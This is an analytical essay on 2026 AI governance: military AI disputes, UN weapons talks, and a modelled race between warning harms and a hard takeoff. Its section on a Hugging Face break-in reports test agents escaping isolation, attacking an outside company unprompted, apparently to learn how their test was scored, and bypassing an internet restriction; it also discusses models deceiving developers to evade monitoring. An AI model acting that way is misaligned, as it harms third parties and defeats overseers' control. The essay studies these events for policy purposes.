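The year's most forceful legal action over military AI was against a company that wanted to limit it. In February, Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from Claude's terms of use. Anthropic refused. The military was already using Claude in classified systems and had reportedly used it in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* ("The conflict between the Pentagon and the company that develops Claude"), which relays Al Jazeera.

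On 3 March, three days after the Minab strike, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon bar its products from defence contracts. The quarrel had started before the strike, so the timing is a coincidence.

Hegseth acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that Hegseth had misused this law and permanently blocked the designation he made under it. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

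The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* treats this difference as decisive. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found this fear reasonable and did not think the law required hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it did. The majority also rejected the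 claim of retaliation, concluding that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. He notes that it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Anthropic's products, but they don't have to until a contracting officer tells them in writing.

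The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments, not companies, answer for wars, and that an officer can't plan around software whose maker may object to the mission. But Anthropic's terms restricted autonomous weapons more clearly than the 2023 directive does, and a company that watched this case has a reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers. The strength of that reason depends on how much exclusion costs. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but investors still bought $81.3 billion of its shares when it sold them to the public in November.

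Anthropic's limits probably wouldn't have saved the school, because Maven is not an autonomous weapon.

### The United Nations talks and the European gap

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty they used to ban blinding lasers. In 2023 they told an expert group to work out the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries were ready to negotiate from the group's draft in September 2025, and more than 70 a year later. Minab happened between those dates and may have persuaded a few governments, but support was already growing.

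In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Roughly 100 states wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The call drew more support partly because an "instrument" can be voluntary.

The convention's review conference in November was supposed to turn this support into a mandate. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a treaty. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. European diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey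 and Israel also resisted binding rules.

On 21 November, negotiators announced a compromise. Countries will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement because a binding treaty remains possible. The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that governments had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

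The result is hard to reconcile with a hopeful argument made in July. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) argued that governments tend to control a technology once people fear an extreme harm from it, as happened with nuclear and biological weapons, and that fear of autonomous weapons could have the same effect. By November fear was widespread, and the Pope and the UN secretary-general had both called for binding rules, but the countries with the most to give up had a veto. Supporters could write their own treaty outside the convention, as they did with landmines, though the main military powers would probably stay out again.

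Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but even a strict treaty on them might not have applied to the Minab strike, the deadliest known case of 2026, because it involved a decision-support system.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act leaves a similar gap. It is binding but doesn't apply to systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. Under the act, a death that an AI system causes directly or indirectly counts as a serious incident, and companies must report it within ten days. If a European army used software like Maven and bombed a school, the act wouldn't require anyone to report the deaths.

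### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR published the results of an independent investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

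Nobody had told the agents to attack the company, and OpenAI did not notice in time to stop them. OpenAI could still shut them down afterwards, so the loss of control was limited.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The break-in was probably a major reason, but OpenAI had also said on 7 August that its next model might have critically dangerous hacking abilities, which alone could have justified a pause. On 31 August, Anthropic said that it had stopped some riskier training for several weeks. Its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, so OpenAI's accident was not the only reason for Anthropic's pause.

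In September, OpenAI went further and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Accounts of the trigger differ. Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, points to an agent that got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press instead links the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved a model it planned to release in October because it didn't reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests.

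No law required these pauses, and OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume. But the pauses temporarily stopped the activity most likely to start a hard takeoff. Neither Congress nor the United Nations did anything comparable in 2026.

### Inquiries, an accord and a channel to China

In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, Axios reported. An inquiry can uncover evidence but can't make rules. At the end of the month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An FTC investigation can lead to enforceable orders. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the break-in can't have prompted it, though it may later have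 given investigators more to look into.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Of all the government responses, it comes closest to addressing a takeoff, but it gives an auditor who spotted the start of one no power to stop it. The break-in, the summer's other incidents and calls for a slowdown from the companies' own leaders probably all helped bring about the accord, but there is no good way to separate their influence.

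Four days earlier, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. Kritski and Almeida note that American and Chinese officials had returned to talks about AI in May, before the break-in. The summer's incidents may still explain why the two governments wanted a channel for incidents in particular. After Chernobyl, governments also agreed first on reporting accidents.

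### State laws and what counts as an incident

California legislators introduced two bills on AI oversight in February 2025, well over a year before the break-in. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state approve independent bodies to certify AI companies' safety practices, though certification would be voluntary. AB 1405 would require people who audit AI systems to register with the state. The break-in can't have prompted these bills, though it could have changed how legislators saw them.

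California and New York had already passed laws on the most capable AI. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, defines such incidents the same way, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

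The law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in would not qualify under that clause. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI's agents were being tested for hacking, not deception, so lawyers could dispute whether this clause applies. The law might therefore not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, the clearest example of loss of control so far.

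Sidhu and colleagues write that most official definitions count only harm that has already happened, and that AI, unlike other dangerous industries, has no widely used system for reporting near misses. These gaps matter for a takeoff because the most useful warnings would come before anyone got hurt. Laws on civilian AI also don't cover Minab, even though the harm there easily passes any threshold.

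### The responses compared

The table lists the main responses. "No" in the last column means that the response, or the process behind it, had begun before the event.

| Sequence | Response | Enforceable? | What it covers | Did the event cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Democrats' letters | No | AI targeting | Yes in March, at least partly in September |
| Military | Hegseth's statement | No | AI targeting | Partly; the policy was old |
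| Military | September hearing | No | Military AI | Unclear |
| Military | Senate draft of the 2027 defence bill | Not unless it becomes law | Small drones | No sign of it |
| Military | Changes to Maven and target reviews | Only inside the military | AI targeting | Yes |
| Military | Wider use of Maven, new command | Only inside the military | More military AI | Probably not |
| Military | Exclusion of Anthropic | Yes, but under challenge | A company's limits on military use | No |
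| Military | UN talks | Not yet | Autonomous weapons | No |
| Military | EU AI Act | Yes | Excludes purely military uses | No |
| Laboratory | Company pauses | No | Training and testing of advanced AI | Partly |
| Laboratory | Hawley's inquiry | No rules so far | OpenAI's conduct | Yes |
| Laboratory | FTC investigation | Could lead to orders | AI companies | No |
| Laboratory | White House accord | No | Superintelligence | Probably in part |
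| Laboratory | US-China channel | No | AI incidents and superintelligence | Talks no; channel perhaps |
| Laboratory | SB 813 and AB 1405 | AB 1405, if enacted | Certification and audits | No |
| Laboratory | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes | Incidents with advanced AI | No |
| Laboratory | Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | AI | No |

None of the binding laws in the table is a response to either event. That may change, since legislatures are slow and less than five months had passed since the break-in by the end of November.

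The harm that killed more than 150 people led mainly to letters and software updates, while OpenAI interrupted the training of some of the most capable AI in the world after a harm that killed nobody. The number of deaths doesn't explain these responses, but control over the system may. OpenAI could stop its own training at any time, and it had customers, investors and possible lawsuits to worry about. The Pentagon could also have stopped using Maven, but the people who died were not Americans, and it would have given up a tool it relied on in a war.

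Whether the harm could be traced to AI may also have affected the response. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents, and outsiders published their findings within seven weeks. After Minab, the Pentagon held the evidence and was still withholding its report nine months later. Opponents of new limits on military AI could truthfully say that nobody had proved AI was to blame.

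Party politics fits the pattern less well. Democrats led the questioning about Minab, and a Republican opened the Senate inquiry into OpenAI. A Republican may find it easier to investigate a company than a war his own president started, but one senator is weak evidence for that.

Two cases aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, because the events differed in so many ways. One was an army's wartime mistake that killed many foreigners and had a disputed cause, while the other was a company's accident at home that killed no one and had a clear cause. The record would look the same whether companies acted only because the cause was clear or only because they feared for their business. The laboratory sequence also isn't a response to a single event, since new incidents kept happening through August and September. And the people who reacted to the break-in already knew about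 Minab, which may have made them more inclined to worry about AI.

Two other kinds of event, neither of them on the public record, would help to separate the explanations. If an army's drones ignored their operators but hurt nobody, the response would show whether a clear loss of control can make a defence ministry act. If an accident at an AI company killed 150 people, the response would show whether deaths lead to stronger action when no government is to blame.

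## How much warning time is needed, and how to divide effort when the order is unknown

OpenAI paused part of its training within about five weeks of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, while the Pentagon still hadn't released its report on the Minab strike after nine months. Such a large difference in response time could determine whether a harm that came before a hard takeoff served as a useful warning.

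Lead time is the time between a visible harm and the start of a takeoff. Response time is the time from the harm to effective regulation. A harm can help people prevent or control a hard takeoff only if the lead time is longer than the response time. For example, if a takeoff starts four years after a disaster, rules that take five years to become effective are too late.

Rob Bensinger doubted that a frightened public would help, but he described one kind of disaster that might. It would happen 20 to 40 years before people would otherwise have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, and a much simpler AI would cause it by accident. More serious technical people would then feel able to talk about frightening outcomes from AI, and progress towards AGI might slow by about five years. Bensinger thought this could bring a real but modest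 improvement, provided that people didn't decide simple accidents were the only real danger and AI researchers didn't turn against safety work. He didn't expect this to happen, partly because he suspected that fewer than 20 years remained before AGI. He also wrote that a disaster could come just six weeks before AI destroyed the world, too late to make any difference.

How much warning time is enough depends on what change people want the harm to prompt. In the early case, he hoped mostly for a shift in what researchers take seriously, which is slow and needs decades. A government could give itself the power to halt one company's training much sooner.

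### What fills the response time

After a disaster, investigators have to find out what part AI played, officials have to agree on a remedy, a legislature has to pass it, and somebody has to enforce it. Any of these steps can stall for reasons unrelated to AI.

In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The next month Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the bill in protest against the war with Iran. It had still not moved by October, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026)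 reports. If the old Congress doesn't pass the bill before then, it lapses. The new committees may well be friendlier to Kelly's idea, but they would have to start again, more than six months after he added the provision.

The wait can also continue after a bill is signed. War on the Rocks adds that the Trump administration has refused to follow some of Congress's directions on defence. It says Congress can't enforce its statutes against an unwilling executive, so it has to withhold money, hold hearings or impeach someone.

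Rules also tend to lag behind technology for more general reasons. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists several causes of this "pacing problem". Developers know more about their products than regulators do and can pay more for talented staff, and interest groups lobby to keep whatever benefits them. Governments could act early, but a technology's effects are hard to foresee before it spreads and hard to change afterwards (the Collingridge dilemma). Clarke and Whittlestone expect faster science to make all this worse. AI that speeds up research would shorten the lead time, but a parliament would still take just as long to pass a law.

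### A model with three numbers

Comparing the yearly chances of a military disaster and a takeoff shows only which is likelier to come first. Adding the response time takes one more step. Suppose that harms serious enough to prompt a response arrive at random, at an average rate of a per year, that a takeoff arrives at a rate of b per year, and that neither affects the other. The response takes R years. The chance that a harm comes first with at least R years to spare is then

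(a ÷ (a + b)) × e^(−b × R)

where e is about 2.718. The first part is the chance that a harm comes before the takeoff. The second is the chance that no takeoff starts during the R years after the harm.

If a = 0.5 (one harm every two years on average), b = 0.2 (an average wait of five years for a takeoff) and R = 3 years, a harm comes first 71% of the time but early enough only 39% of the time. Raising b to 0.5 lowers these figures to 50% and 11%. If b stays at 0.2 and R falls to one year, a harm still comes first 71% of the time, but it comes early enough 58% of the time.

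A response that arrives in time can still be useless if it covers only targeting, so we have to multiply the 39% by the chance that the response is effective. If that chance is 25%, the result is about 10%.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured a, b or R, and the formula is more useful for showing which of them matter. More frequent disasters, for example, would help little. With b = 0.2 and R = 3, disasters that came ten times as often would raise the chance only from 39% to 53%. No frequency could raise it above 55%, because even if a disaster happened tomorrow, there would be a 45% chance that the takeoff started before the rules were ready.

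Failing to recognise AI's part in a harm, as happened for years after the Barisha attack, reduces the chance of a timely response more. If people traced only one harm in five to AI, the effective value of *a* would drop from 0.5 to 0.1, and that chance would drop from 39% to 18%.

### Where the model breaks down

The independence assumption fails if war hastens a takeoff, as it might by pushing governments to build stronger AI. If the war that causes the disaster also doubles b afterward, from 0.2 to 0.4, a harm still comes first 71% of the time, but the chance that it comes early enough falls from 39% to 22%. If the disaster instead frightened companies into slowing down and b halved to 0.1, that chance would rise from 39% to 53%.

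The model also keeps b constant, so a takeoff that hasn't already happened is no more likely in 2035 than in 2027. Many forecasters would reject that assumption. If b climbs as AI improves, a harm in 2027 leaves more time before takeoff than the same harm in 2032, and the formula doesn't include that difference.

A slower takeoff leaves more time to respond. Suppose the takeoff lasts two years and rules that arrive at the end can still help. Work on rules that take three years would then need to start only one year before the takeoff begins, which gives the same 58% as cutting the response time to one year. The two years might help much less if companies or governments became too powerful to regulate before the takeoff ended.

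### Waiting, preparing or starting now

People who worry mainly about a takeoff have three broad choices. They can wait for a harm and then press for rules. They can prepare drafts, evidence and allies beforehand, so that the rules come sooner after a harm. Or they can try to get the rules without a harm. The table gives the chance that the rules are in force before the takeoff, with a = 0.5 throughout.

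| Takeoff rate per year (b) | Wait for a harm, rules take 3 years | Prepare, so rules take 1 year after a harm | Start now, rules take 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 78% | 86% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 58% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 30% | 22% |

Preparation makes little difference if a takeoff is probably far off. It nearly triples the chance of being in time if a takeoff is probably near, but that chance is still poor.

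The last column favors starting now because it assumes that governments are as willing to act today as after a disaster. In the model, waiting is worthwhile only if a disaster would make an effective response sufficiently more likely. With b = 0.2, it would have to make one 1.4 times as likely, for example by raising its chance from 25% to 35%. With b = 0.5, it would have to double the chance, which a shocking enough event could easily do. But campaigners who fail now can usually try again after a disaster, with better drafts, so the possibility of a disaster is a poor reason to put off the first attempt unless failing would use up goodwill they will need later.

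Bensinger would not wait for a warning shot. He thought the work that mattered was slow, unglamorous and done early, above all finding out how to make very capable AI do what its makers intend. He thought it foolish for researchers to plan to start on that problem only after a disaster. A popular podcast that led AI researchers to talk more seriously about catastrophe excited him more than any warning shot. David Krueger, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also advise against waiting, though they put more hope in governments than Bensinger did in 2022.

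One danger of preparing is that people prepare the wrong thing. One participant in the discussion with Bensinger feared that Congress would write rules using criteria that made sense to Congress, and might accidentally outlaw some of the most promising ways to make AI safe. Drafting the rules early would at least give safety researchers time to catch such a mistake.

### Autonomous weapons as a rehearsal

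Some people hope that governments can use military AI to practise controlling AI more generally. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argued in 2020 that autonomous weapons are an early test of whether governments can control AI at all. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns both against autonomous weapons and for limits on superintelligence.

Aguirre argued that bodies such as the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that sets common policy standards, usually leave military questions out of their work on AI because agreement is easier without them. In a race for AGI, though, national security would be the main obstacle to agreement. Governments would need practice at bargaining over AI with their armed forces taking part, and he thought autonomous weapons were the easiest subject to practise on. The public disliked them, most AI researchers opposed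 an arms race in them, and no strong industry yet depended on them. An agreement would also show rivals that they could all be safer if they held back together.

He also saw technical parallels with AGI. It is easier to build a weapon that kills effectively than one that kills only when the law allows. A weapon that can refuse illegal orders might refuse other orders too, but if it can't refuse, a commander could use it for a massacre. AGI developers face a similar dilemma about obedience.

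Clarke and Whittlestone make a similar case in a footnote. They find it hard to tell a plausible story in which autonomous weapons directly cause a global catastrophe, but they think governing these weapons well would be "a valuable dry-run and precedent for governance of advanced AI."

Critics on the forum LessWrong answered Aguirre that a treaty on weapons might be the wrong preparation for AGI. One saw at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from efforts to automate science or sell profitable services, which a treaty about warfare would not cover. He also thought that a rule requiring a human in the loop was too weak, because a person could press "confirm" every time without understanding anything. He wanted to see a workable proposal before a campaign, and feared that a bad treaty would use up the goodwill that governments and companies had for later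 rules. Another critic thought that past campaigns for regulation had often exaggerated and done harm, and that the institute would lose the trust it needed for rules on AGI if it backed a poor rule on weapons.

Aguirre doubted that goodwill runs out in this way. He expected one agreement to make the next easier by setting precedents and creating mechanisms for it. If he had to choose, he would prefer a sensible treaty on powerful AI to one on weapons, but he didn't believe he had to. He conceded that the work would be less relevant if AGI emerged in private companies with little military involvement. Because nobody knew whether it would, he wanted to plan for both possibilities.

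Another objection is that a ban would remove a chance to practise making AI safe. Bogosian's *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* argues that armies are a good place to test AI for safety, because their equipment has to be robust and ethics panels and international watchdogs monitor them. He wants AI safety researchers to help set the standards instead of campaigning against the weapons, so that civilian AI can use the standards later. (Bogosian, a former artilleryman, disclosed that he had begun a research proposal for the US Army, and said that his views were older than the proposal.) Minab is evidence against his claim about oversight, because the watchdogs saw almost nothing beforehand and the Pentagon had cut most of the staff who might have looked.

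António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. By late that year, governments had instead given themselves until 2028 to work out an instrument that may turn out to be voluntary. Stanciuc reports that countries that wanted binding rules softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in the Los Angeles Times that technology is moving faster than diplomacy.

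Limiting weapons had stopped being the easy case, so the failure to do it is less discouraging for a treaty on superintelligence than it would otherwise be. A commenter had warned Aguirre that agreement would get harder as the weapons became useful on the battlefield, and the war in Ukraine made them very useful. If Krueger is right that leaders would fear superintelligence for their own sake, they might also accept limits on it more readily than limits on drones. The United States and China began to talk about superintelligence in September 2026 without first settling anything about drones, so talks, at least, evidently don't depend on prior success with weapons.

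Failed negotiations over autonomous weapons can still offer lessons for preparing for a takeoff. The title of the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) continues, "We must take the issue elsewhere." The lesson is to avoid forums in which any one state can block a decision, but it may not apply to a takeoff. A landmine treaty protected many people without the great powers because every country that joined stopped laying mines, whereas a superintelligence treaty without the United States or China would leave out the countries most likely to build it.

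The institute isn't relying only on the rehearsal. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN in September for pacing and coordination in AI development, and asked for practical solutions to go with them.

### Reasons that don't depend on a takeoff

Other people work on the risks of military AI because it can hurt people now. At the congressional hearing in September, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International warned that AI can speed up targeting so much that nobody can tell whether a person thought about a strike. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, worries that autonomous weapons won't be able to tell a fighting soldier from one who is wounded or trying to surrender. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) also reports that Ukrainian civilians describe drones hunting them as they shop or go to school. People still steer those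 drones remotely, so a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't stop the attacks.

*Position*, a 2024 paper from a machine-learning conference, argues that autonomous weapons had recently received much less attention than superintelligence, although the danger from them is nearer and depends on fewer assumptions about how technology will develop. By replacing soldiers, these weapons make it politically easier to start a war. People can accept that claim without having any opinion about takeoffs.

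Aguirre thinks the harm could also be enormous. He estimated that a tiny drone with an explosive charge might soon cost about $100. If half the drones failed and delivery doubled the cost, killing one person would cost $400 and killing 100,000 would cost $40 million, far less than a nuclear weapons programme. A critic replied that drones this cheap fly only about 100 metres, that the first explosions would warn everyone else, and that most people are indoors or in vehicles at any given time.

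Their larger disagreement was about whether autonomous weapons would start wars. Aguirre used estimates of between 0.5% and 20% for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, and assumed that such a war would kill between one and seven billion people. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth (from 10% to 11%, say), expected deaths would rise by between 500,000 and 150 million. His critic replied that machines might also replace soldiers who would otherwise die. If they cut the 87,000 yearly deaths in wars involving states by a quarter, they would save about 650,000 people over three decades. The critic accepted that an increase of a tenth in the chance of nuclear war would outweigh this, but thought a tenth was too pessimistic. Nobody had good evidence for either figure. The case for treating these weapons as a global danger depends heavily on the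 guess about nuclear war, which doesn't affect the case for protecting people in Minab or Kharkiv.

The timing of a takeoff matters somewhat even to someone who cares only about present victims. A safeguard that saves 200 people a year would save 4,000 before a takeoff 20 years away, but only 400 before one two years away. A cheap safeguard is still worth having for two years.

### Measures for either order

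When nobody knows whether harm from military AI or a hard takeoff will come first, measures that help in both cases, such as incident reporting, are attractive. Good reports would shorten the dispute over the cause of a military strike. A laboratory's report that AI agents had bypassed their limits might also give warning before a takeoff.

Existing schemes for escalating AI incidents handle both military harm and loss of control poorly. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria based on AI laws and older fields such as public health and banking, then applied them to ten cases to see which would lead to an international response. A case of military AI targeting was excluded at the second step, because the criteria keep the military exemptions in existing law, however severe the harm. A loss-of-control case, about an autonomous agent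 with misaligned strategic behaviour, led only to an alert, the middle of three possible outcomes.

Gomez and colleagues want some events to be reported before anyone gets hurt. Governments must already report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. Their criteria treat a developer's loss of control over its AI, and the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), the same way.

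Military incidents would have to be reported separately, perhaps to an inspector with a security clearance, because no army will publish its target lists. The army would also have to know what happened. According to Oliverio, Klasing told the hearing that the American military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributed to a wrongful strike. In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that a system for managing data on civilian harm had run out of money. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, added that reconstructing how a complex AI arrived at a recommendation can be difficult. Records would have to include what the officers saw at the time as well as the software's output.

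Drafted legislation also has some value in either order, but less than it seems. After a harm, a finished draft saves months. If no harm comes, it helps only if something else, such as a scare at an AI company, persuades legislators to pass it in time. The draft also has to cover the right subject. Kelly's provision would be ready after a drone disaster, but it concerns lethal force and doesn't cover AI that designs better AI.

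Human control of nuclear launch is the third candidate. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 already provides that AI must not weaken nuclear safeguards or the practice of keeping a human in the loop. The National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China’s pledge on human control* reports that on 15 September 2026 two Democrats, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, asked President Trump to obtain the same commitment from President Xi. Xi and President Biden had affirmed the principle of human control in November 2024, but without any means of checking compliance.

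The subtitle of the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn this principle into "operational safeguards". They are needed for the same reason as with target lists. A president who has a few minutes to decide and only an AI's summary of the radar data to go on is in control in name only. Useful safeguards might include a warning channel that uses no AI, or a minimum time for reflection.

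Such safeguards would help prevent what could be the worst military accident, in which an AI wrongly reports an incoming attack and a government fires back. They could also matter in a takeoff, if a government considered striking first because it saw its rival pulling ahead. They would be less useful against a hostile superintelligence. Writing about autonomous weapons, Bogosian argues that a superintelligence could use manipulation, hacking, biotechnology or its own robots, so keeping one set of weapons out of its reach would hardly limit it.

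The table compares these measures with some that suit mainly one order.

| Measure | If harm comes years before a takeoff | If a takeoff comes first, and soon |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, including near misses | Settle the cause faster | Might reveal early signs |
| Drafted limits on AI research | Shorten the response | Help only if already law |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Prevents the worst accident | Steadies a crisis between states |
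| A second check of every target | Saves lives | Almost no effect |
| A campaign planned for after a disaster | Could win new rules | Never starts |
| Safety methods that suit only today's AI | Probably out of date by the takeoff | Could matter a great deal |

Better checks on the targets military AI selects can't help with a takeoff, whether it comes before or after a military disaster. But a lasting measure against a takeoff, such as a tested way to halt automated AI research within hours, is useful in either order and is wasted only if no takeoff ever happens.

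### What would change the ranking

The expected date of a takeoff changes the ranking most. The UN's experts are due to report in about two years. With b = 0.5, there is only a 37% chance that no takeoff starts before then, and a treaty would take longer. Someone who accepts that value of b should put most of their effort into companies' own safeguards and powers that governments already have. With b = 0.05, the chance is 90%, so a weapons treaty would have time to save lives and perhaps to serve as a precedent.

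Which preparation is most useful also depends on where the takeoff starts. Experience of negotiating with armed forces is very useful if a defence ministry runs the decisive project, but a law on incident reports or a good relationship with a regulator is probably more useful if a company does. A government takeover of the leading companies would move the answer back towards Aguirre's.

The answer also depends on how much harm military AI could do by itself. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* takes its name from the Future of Life Institute's 2017 film about tiny killer drones, which some critics called a distraction from self-improving AI. It lists four conditions for autonomous weapons to become a global catastrophic risk: AGI arrives late compared with narrower AI and manufacturing, drones cost less than a dollar each, defences fall behind, and armies adopt swarms as strategic weapons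 against civilians. The first condition makes the size of the military danger depend on the order of events, because if AGI comes soon, there isn't time to build the swarms. According to the paper, even if all four conditions were met, drones alone would be unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, though they could contribute to such a threat.

Anyone who thinks that war hastens a takeoff has a reason to work on military AI, even if they care only about the takeoff. In the model, preventing a doubling of b after a disaster is worth 17 percentage points, nearly as much as cutting the response time from three years to one. That favours work that makes wars less likely or keeps them small. More accurate targeting wouldn't prevent the doubling, and might even make governments keener on AI.

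People who agree on the facts can still disagree about which risk deserves more effort because their values differ, and no forecast would settle that disagreement. Someone who gives great weight to all the generations that extinction would prevent may prefer a tiny reduction in takeoff risk to saving thousands of lives in war, while someone who thinks governments owe most to the people their own weapons endanger will not.

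People's skills also limit how much effort can move from one problem to the other. A lawyer who knows the law of war can help a great deal with target reviews but very little with working out whether an AI is deceiving its developers. If she switched to takeoff work because a new forecast pointed to an earlier takeoff, she might need two years to become useful, which could be too late if the forecast is right.
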